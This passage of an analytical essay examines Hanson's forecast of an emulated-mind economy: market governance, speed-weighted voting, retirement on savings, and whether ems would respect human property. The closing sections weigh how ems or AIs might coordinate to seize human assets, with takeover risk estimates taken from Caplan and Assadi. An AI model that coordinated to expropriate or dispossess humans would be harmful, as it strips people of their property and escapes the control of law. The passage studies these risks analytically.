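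*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how someone proposing a policy can push the price for adoption above the price for rejection without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that a handful of people may determine how such a market works, even if members approve it in a routine vote. So an em city run by markets would still have politics, much of it about who reviews proposals and designs the markets.

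Hanson expects em cities to divide up space through combinatorial auctions, in which bidders name prices for combinations of plots. Em cities pack hardware densely around cooling pipes that fill about half the city's volume, so the value of a plot depends heavily on its neighbours. Suppose one firm offers 10 for two adjoining plots and nothing for either alone, while two other firms offer 6 for the first and 5 for the second. The auction gives the plots to the two firms bidding separately, because their bids total 11, and no planner has to judge who needs the space. Hanson thinks such auctions could replace central zoning and avoid much of the lobbying that comes with it. They get harder to run as cities grow, since even twenty plots allow more than a million combinations.

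### Voting among copies

Someone still has to set the goals that these markets serve. A city that maximized the value of its land, for instance, might adopt policies that raised rents and left most residents worse off. If residents choose the goals by voting, the city has to decide how many votes a clan gets.

Giving each em one vote works badly because a clan can create voters. It could make a million copies the night before an election and run them slowly to save money. Under speed-weighted voting, each em has votes in proportion to its speed. A million ems running at one-thousandth speed cost about as much to run as 1,000 ems at full speed. The slow group would have 1,000 times as many votes as the fast group under equal voting, but the same number under speed-weighted voting.

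If votes are weighted by speed, a clan gains nothing by swapping one fast em for many slow ones, but clans that spend more on hardware get more votes. A rich clan could rent extra machines for election day, so the city would have to average speeds over a longer period. It would also have to know how fast every em was running on every private computer. Hanson considers the rule feasible but concedes that it needs intrusive monitoring.

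Speed-weighted voting can also be defended as fair. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post about democracy among ems, one commenter notes that four years of a government feel like forty to an em running at ten times human speed. Another objects that if money buys speed, the rule means "more power to rich people". The first replies that the rich probably have cheaper ways to buy influence. This is a weak defence because the rule would still give them an additional way, especially since Hanson estimated in his 2012 talk that the richest individual in an em world would own about 3% of all wealth, compared with 0.02% today.

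Other commenters on *Ideas wanted* would change who gets a vote. One suggests that an em share its vote with each copy it makes, so the total never changes. Copying would then bring no political gain, but if an em had a hundred descendants, each would have only about a hundredth of a vote. In Hanson's scenario, the thousand leading clans would have roughly a thousand votes between them, while billions of uncopied humans would keep one each. The ems who did nearly all the work would be unlikely to accept that for long.

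Another suggestion is to make new copies wait for the vote, as children do, until they have diverged from the original. The rule would have to specify whether the wait is in subjective or calendar time. Eighteen subjective years pass in less than a week for a kilo-em, so a clan would only need to plan a week ahead to gain votes, whereas eighteen calendar years would outlast the whole em era. A third idea is to build a leader from memories contributed by every citizen, with duplicates counting only once. Hanson assumes that nobody can combine parts of different minds, which rules this out.

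Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write more generally in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer no voting formula and call their propositions very tentative. They raise the possibility of limiting the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, even if those copies have the same moral status as anyone else. This would discourage illegal copying, but it would penalize the copies for what their maker did. Hanson's rule leaves copying unrestricted and changes how the city counts votes. Both approaches require the state to know what is running on private computers, as Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge. To limit the intrusion, they suggest digital inspectors much like Hanson's police spurs.

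### Speed, rulers and coalitions

Speed-weighted voting would give the most votes to ems who already had the most prestige. In the talk, Hanson says fast ems would tend to be older and richer than slow ones, to be their bosses, and to host the meetings. They would also tend to win arguments, because an em running eight times faster than its opponent has eight hours to prepare for every hour the opponent has.

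Hanson expects ems to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below, which creates distinct classes. Distance reinforces these classes because signals take time to travel. An em running at 16 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality with others up to about 1,000 kilometres away, but at 256 times human speed the limit is about 60 kilometres. Faster ems therefore tend to pay for space near the city centre, where others of their speed are close by.

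Strong rulers also become more feasible. A human dictator depends on ministers and generals who may plot or hide things, and has no time to check most of what they do. An em ruler can run faster than its subjects and put its own spurs in the posts that need the most trust. Hanson adds that it could use safes to reassure citizens. However, spurs share the ruler's blind spots, and safes can't reassure citizens if the ruler refuses to use them. Bostrom and Shulman note that exact copies of minds committed to enforcing a rule could make institutions extremely stable, whether the rule protects minorities or a tyrant.

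Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities where no single ruler takes over. Suppose three clans with equal votes are dividing a budget of 100. Two of them agree to take 50 each. The third, which would get nothing, offers one of them 60 and keeps 40. The clan now left out offers the third clan 50, and the bargaining starts again, because under any division two clans could do better by joining against the other. Human parliaments have this problem too, but clans would be unusually disciplined blocs. Hanson expects high costs from the lobbying and repeated changes of policy.

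Hanson says ems may try many policies to limit such politics. Some institutions he expects for other reasons could help. Auctions leave officials fewer favours to hand out, and lobbyists cannot easily approach a random jury of voters before its members are chosen. But in a city of big clans, most jurors will come from big clans, and a winning coalition could abolish the jury or rewrite the auction rules.

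### Would competition select these institutions?

Hanson argues that competition produces more efficient social institutions just as it produces more efficient machines. His list of possible new practices includes markets, auctions, more performance pay, and the sale of votes and citizenship. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander objects that assuming institutions will become more efficient lets Hanson forecast the reforms he already favours. He compares the assumption to Watkins's prediction that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient.

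The comparison is a little unfair, because bad management is more likely to bankrupt a firm than bad spelling is to ruin a language. Selection among em firms could happen, but it would have little time to work. A firm that grew 5% more than its rivals every month would be only about three times their size after two years, by which time Hanson expects the em era to be over. Better practices would therefore have to spread mainly through imitation and takeovers, and he expects hostile takeovers to get more support.

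The argument that competition favors efficient practices is weaker for cities. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few big city-states, so competition has few cities to select among, and an em whose team and employer are in one city cannot easily move to another. He also forecasts wasteful coalition politics, which implies that some inefficient practices would survive.

Present-day evidence gives Hanson little support. Firms already compete, and he described decision markets in print in 1999, yet Alexander writes that Hanson has promoted prediction markets for decades with only "varying levels of success". One possible reason is that managers dislike having a market publicly price their judgement, and em managers would be human enough to feel the same.

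Competition also rewards whatever helps a group grow, which may not be what its members or neighbours want. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. Hanson suggests that competitive clans may commit to decision markets that promote their profit or long-term influence. A clan that did this well might outgrow the others and then use its influence to rewrite the city's voting rules.

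## Savings, retirement and the security of property

### Slow retirement

A clan that rewrote a city's rules could do the most harm to retired ems, who earn nothing and live on what they own. Every em that keeps running eventually retires, because its mind grows less flexible with experience. New hardware would not help, because the software itself has aged. Hanson allows up to a few subjective centuries before younger ems take over, though he usually puts a career at about one century.

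An em on a subsistence wage can't save much, but it may not need much. Running costs are proportional to speed, so a retiree can slow down until the return on its savings pays the bill. With speed as a multiple of human speed:

sustainable speed = (yearly return × savings) ÷ yearly cost of running at human speed

In an example on Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes an em that has $10 when a bond pays 1% a year and running at human speed costs $100 a year. Putting the $10 in the bond yields $0.10 a year, enough to run the em at one-thousandth of human speed indefinitely. It would experience about a week every twenty years. If it spent the $10 all at once, it would get about five subjective weeks and then stop.

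The formula fails at very low speeds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slow em needs less computing than a fast one but about as much memory, so running slower no longer saves money once memory is the main cost. If storage cost Alexander's retiree $0.05 a year, only half the interest would be left for computing, and its speed would halve. At $0.10 it could not run at all. Alexander describes a stranger solution, in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one, chosen at random, end on retirement day. A thousand copies with $10 each would give the survivor $10,000, enough for full human speed. On average, the copies gain only what the group saves by storing one mind instead of a thousand.

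If savings kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, they would grow about 4,000-fold in a calendar year, far more than Alexander's 1%. A kilo-em lives through about 83 subjective years in a month, so its savings would grow by only about 0.8% per subjective year (2^(1/83) − 1). Hanson remarked in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to fast ems, making investing less attractive to them. A slow retiree would see its savings multiply in very little subjective time.

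Political change also seems faster to a slow retiree. At one-thousandth of human speed, a retiree would live through the year or two of the em era in less than a subjective day. Alexander jokes that someone will probably bomb the data centre within a couple of the retiree's subjective minutes. Hanson also says in the book that instability in em civilization limits how long a retiree can expect to live.

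Slowing down to live on interest gives a retiree more expected experience than spending everything at once only if the yearly return is higher than the yearly risk of losing everything. A retiree with a 2% yearly risk will last fifty years on average. At one-thousandth speed that is about two and a half subjective weeks, half of what it could have had by spending the $10 immediately. Savings that doubled every month would justify accepting a lot of risk, but a 1% bond would not.

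### What humans live on

Biological humans are in much the same position as slow retirees, except that they cannot choose their speed. Copying drives down their wages along with everyone else's. Hanson thought in 1994, however, that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early ems would lack ordinary bodies. He also expected total wealth to rise, counting land, company shares and the earning power of ems. People who owned a bit of everything, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, would gain more from their capital than they lost in wages. This depends on ems spending much of their wages on loan repayments.

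The result is harsh for people without capital. In an economy that doubled monthly, someone who set aside each month's expenses in advance and invested the rest would get steadily richer if they started with more than two months' expenses. Someone who started with one month's expenses would have nothing left to invest. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson recalls that most horses could not earn their keep when cars replaced them. Horses owned no shares in car companies, and many people also own no such shares.

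Hanson therefore advised readers in 1994 to diversify. They could buy mutual funds and real estate, sell fractions of their future wages, or, failing that, save more. He worried that tax laws encouraged people to put too much of their wealth into houses, and that people who had failed to diversify would later demand that politicians fix the mistake. Selling future wages would work only if people did it early, since buyers who expected ems would pay very little for those wages.

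Even humans who do well would own a shrinking part of the economy. If they started with 90% of all capital, earned 100% a month as the economy doubled, and spent half of what they earned, their share would fall to about 3% after a year. Their wealth would be about 130 times larger, but the economy would be 4,096 times larger. Hanson describes such people as marginalized. Caplan objected on Econlib that nobody would call foragers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. In a rejoinder, he compared humans to General Motors shareholders, who don't need pity just because they don't assemble the cars themselves. He is right about the first few months, but after a year at these rates humans would be rich minority shareholders, and their wealth would buy less of anything in fixed supply. Hanson's example in *Seek Peace, Not Values* is sea views, for which richer neighbours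 can outbid them.

### Taxing copies

Some of the people who lost their wages would ask governments for help. Hanson argued in 1994 that politicians who felt forced to act should tax ems and their copies to compensate the losers, rather than ban copying. A tax would slow the growth of wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than in a world without ems. A ban would probably only delay copying until some country allowed it. By then hardware would be cheaper, so the first few ems could run fast and copy themselves widely before anyone else caught up, which would make the outcome more unequal. Hanson conceded that governments often fail to find deals that benefit everyone, partly because they have to work out who has actually lost.

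Hanson added in a footnote that the tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. A person who has lost a salary but still owns a house may be far wealthier than any of the thousand ems who fund the compensation. Redistribution among ems could have the same effect. He says in the book that policies aimed at inequality between families, which has motivated most redistribution in the past, would move money from poor ems to rich ones. For example, a clan of a million ems with $1 each owns twice as much as a clan of a thousand with $500 each. If a city taxed the richer clan to help the poorer one, ems with $1 would be paying ems with $500.

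If a city guaranteed every em a minimum income, counting each copy separately, a clan could get more support by making more poor copies. To prevent that, the city would have to limit copying or stop paying for new copies.

### Why ems might leave human property alone

Owning capital helps humans only if ems let them keep it. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees. Workers could overpower pensioners and take their savings, but doing so would endanger the legal and financial system they rely on too, and many have parents or friends who are pensioners. Ems do not expect to become human, but they do expect to retire, and a city that had robbed one group of slow, idle owners might rob retired ems next. Alexander adds that em retirees might win as much political influence as retired people have now and use it to protect everyone who is slow and rich.

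The argument goes back to 1994, when Hanson asked why short people do not rise up one night and kill all the tall people. His reasons included that blond people might be next and that short people have tall friends. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore wanted ems to live and work among humans, and to lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. Following the warning about taxes would limit how much his own compensation scheme could raise.

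Hanson later put more weight on law than on friendship. In a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree cares less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respect property, and is safest if the inhabitants settle their own disputes under the same law that protects the retiree's property. *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, recommends strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that later generations would fear that breaking them would unravel all contract law. Older generations could also use such contracts to pay younger ones to stay loyal to them. Hanson grants that this might not work in every scenario.

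Friendship between ems and humans would be a weak protection for human property in the world Hanson forecasts. Humans in the book live far from the em cities, and a kilo-em who waited a minute for a human's answer would have waited almost seventeen subjective hours. Most ems would have no human friends, and the integration Hanson recommended in 1994 would exist mainly in banks, courts and share registers. But ems would also have less to gain from seizing human capital as the human share fell. Seizing it would make ems ten times richer when humans own 90% of capital, but only about 3% richer once humans own 3%. The temptation is therefore greatest early on, when humans are also best able to defend themselves.

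Ems could also ruin humans without breaking any contract. A reader commenting on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. The AIs would subsidize oxygen for life for everyone already breathing it and charge newcomers the market rate. The reader also noted that hyperinflation could wipe out old fortunes. Humans' shares and deeds would remain valid in both cases, so Hanson's mechanism offers little defence. A city that changed the air or the currency would not set a precedent for robbing em retirees, provided it protected their savings from inflation.

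### Caplan's calculation

On Econlib, Caplan pointed out that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. The chance over n generations is 1 − 0.995^n, which is 39% for n = 100.

For kilo-ems, a hundred generations in a calendar year means one every ten subjective years, which is short for ems whose careers last a century. With thirty-year generations there are about 33 in a year, and the risk falls to 15%. If a generation lasts as long as a career, there are only ten, and the risk is 5%. Over a two-year em era these risks rise to about 28% and 10%. Caplan did not specify the length of a generation. His hundred generations a year would also fit 25-year generations of ems running at 2,500 times human speed.

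The formula also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent. But the 0.5% may instead reflect doubt about what kind of society ems will build. If there is a 0.5% chance that they build a society that robs humans at the first opportunity, and otherwise they never rob humans, the total risk stays at 0.5% however many generations pass. The truth is probably in between. Stable courts in one generation make stable courts more likely in the next, but each generation also brings new rulers and crises.

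Caplan offered no evidence for 0.5%, and it looks optimistic compared with human history. With 25-year generations, it implies one great confiscation every 5,000 years. The Bolsheviks took over Russia's private insurers within about a year of seizing power, and many Islamic charitable endowments, which their founders had meant to last forever, eventually lost their property to governments. Some arrangements do last, such as the 200-year trusts that Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, both of which paid out. But few fortunes survive that long, and a kilo-em experiences 200 years in under two and a half calendar months. Em society might change more gradually than ours, since 0.8% growth a year is slow by modern standards. Still, to keep the risk below 5% over a hundred generations, ems would have to reduce it to about 0.05% per generation, and nobody has shown that they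 could.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. Hanson had written of "a reasonable hope", without telling people not to worry, and he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era. Caplan was not satisfied and asked, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?" Hanson's reply clarifies that he had not promised safety, but it does not rebut the calculation. Caplan himself does not expect the catastrophe, because he thinks employers would select ems too docile to rebel. He argues that Hanson, who expects ems with ordinary human ambitions, should worry more.

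### The same argument for AI

Guive Assadi applies Hanson's mechanism to AI in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He wants AIs to have the right to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose in a revolt. He asks why the other 49 American states do not amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. His answer is that they could win a war over it, but everyone would then wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. His historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, when industrial output fell by about 80%. A civil war was under way at the time, so confiscation was not the only cause.

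Assadi cites Hanson's 2009 post and, like him, assumes that humans will eventually live purely on what they own. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* also proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. On Assadi's reading, their case depends on AIs still wanting to buy human labour. If so, the proposal would give humans little protection in Hanson's world, where ems do almost every job better.

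In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested that AIs could let only the useful keep their property. That would dispossess humans, who produce nothing, and spare every AI that still works. Assadi answered that an AI that is useful today will one day be obsolete, so it will not want a rule that dispossesses the useless. Filan replied that engineers might keep upgrading the same AIs, and would prefer to build ones with no wish to retire. Hanson's argument is stronger on this point, because nobody in his scenario can redesign an em's brain, so ems do become obsolete and have to live on their savings.

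Ems may be more dangerous than AIs because they may be better at acting together. Assadi admits that his argument weakens if some AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need general property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He doubts that AIs will coordinate that well, since even rational parties hide information and break promises. But em clans come closer than most groups, and the thousand leading clans could agree to take human assets and spare each other's far more easily than short people could plan a massacre. Each clan would still have to trust the other 999 not to turn on it afterwards.

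Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that more capable beings might one day do the same to them. Assadi replied that pigs cannot understand a trade or return a favour, whereas Amazon leaves a beach ice-cream seller alone even though he could never understand its corporate structure. The Amazon comparison suits ems well because they have human minds and would inherit human ideas of ownership. But Amazon and the seller are both subject to a government stronger than either of them, and an em world might have no such government over humans and ems.

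Filan then proposed a version of Caplan's problem, apparently without having Caplan in mind. Each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing something, and after the first seizure the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another. If each theft made the next more likely, the outcome would be worse than Caplan's formula implies.

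Assadi's history is also consistent with partial theft. He argues that conquerors seldom take everything, and notes that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. But he accepts that Thomas Jefferson's plan to push Native Americans into selling most of their land, in exchange for ploughs and training, made economic sense for the United States, whether or not it was just. He guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't, but these estimates leave out smaller losses. If a city took half of every retiree's savings, for example, each em living on interest would have to run at half its former speed.
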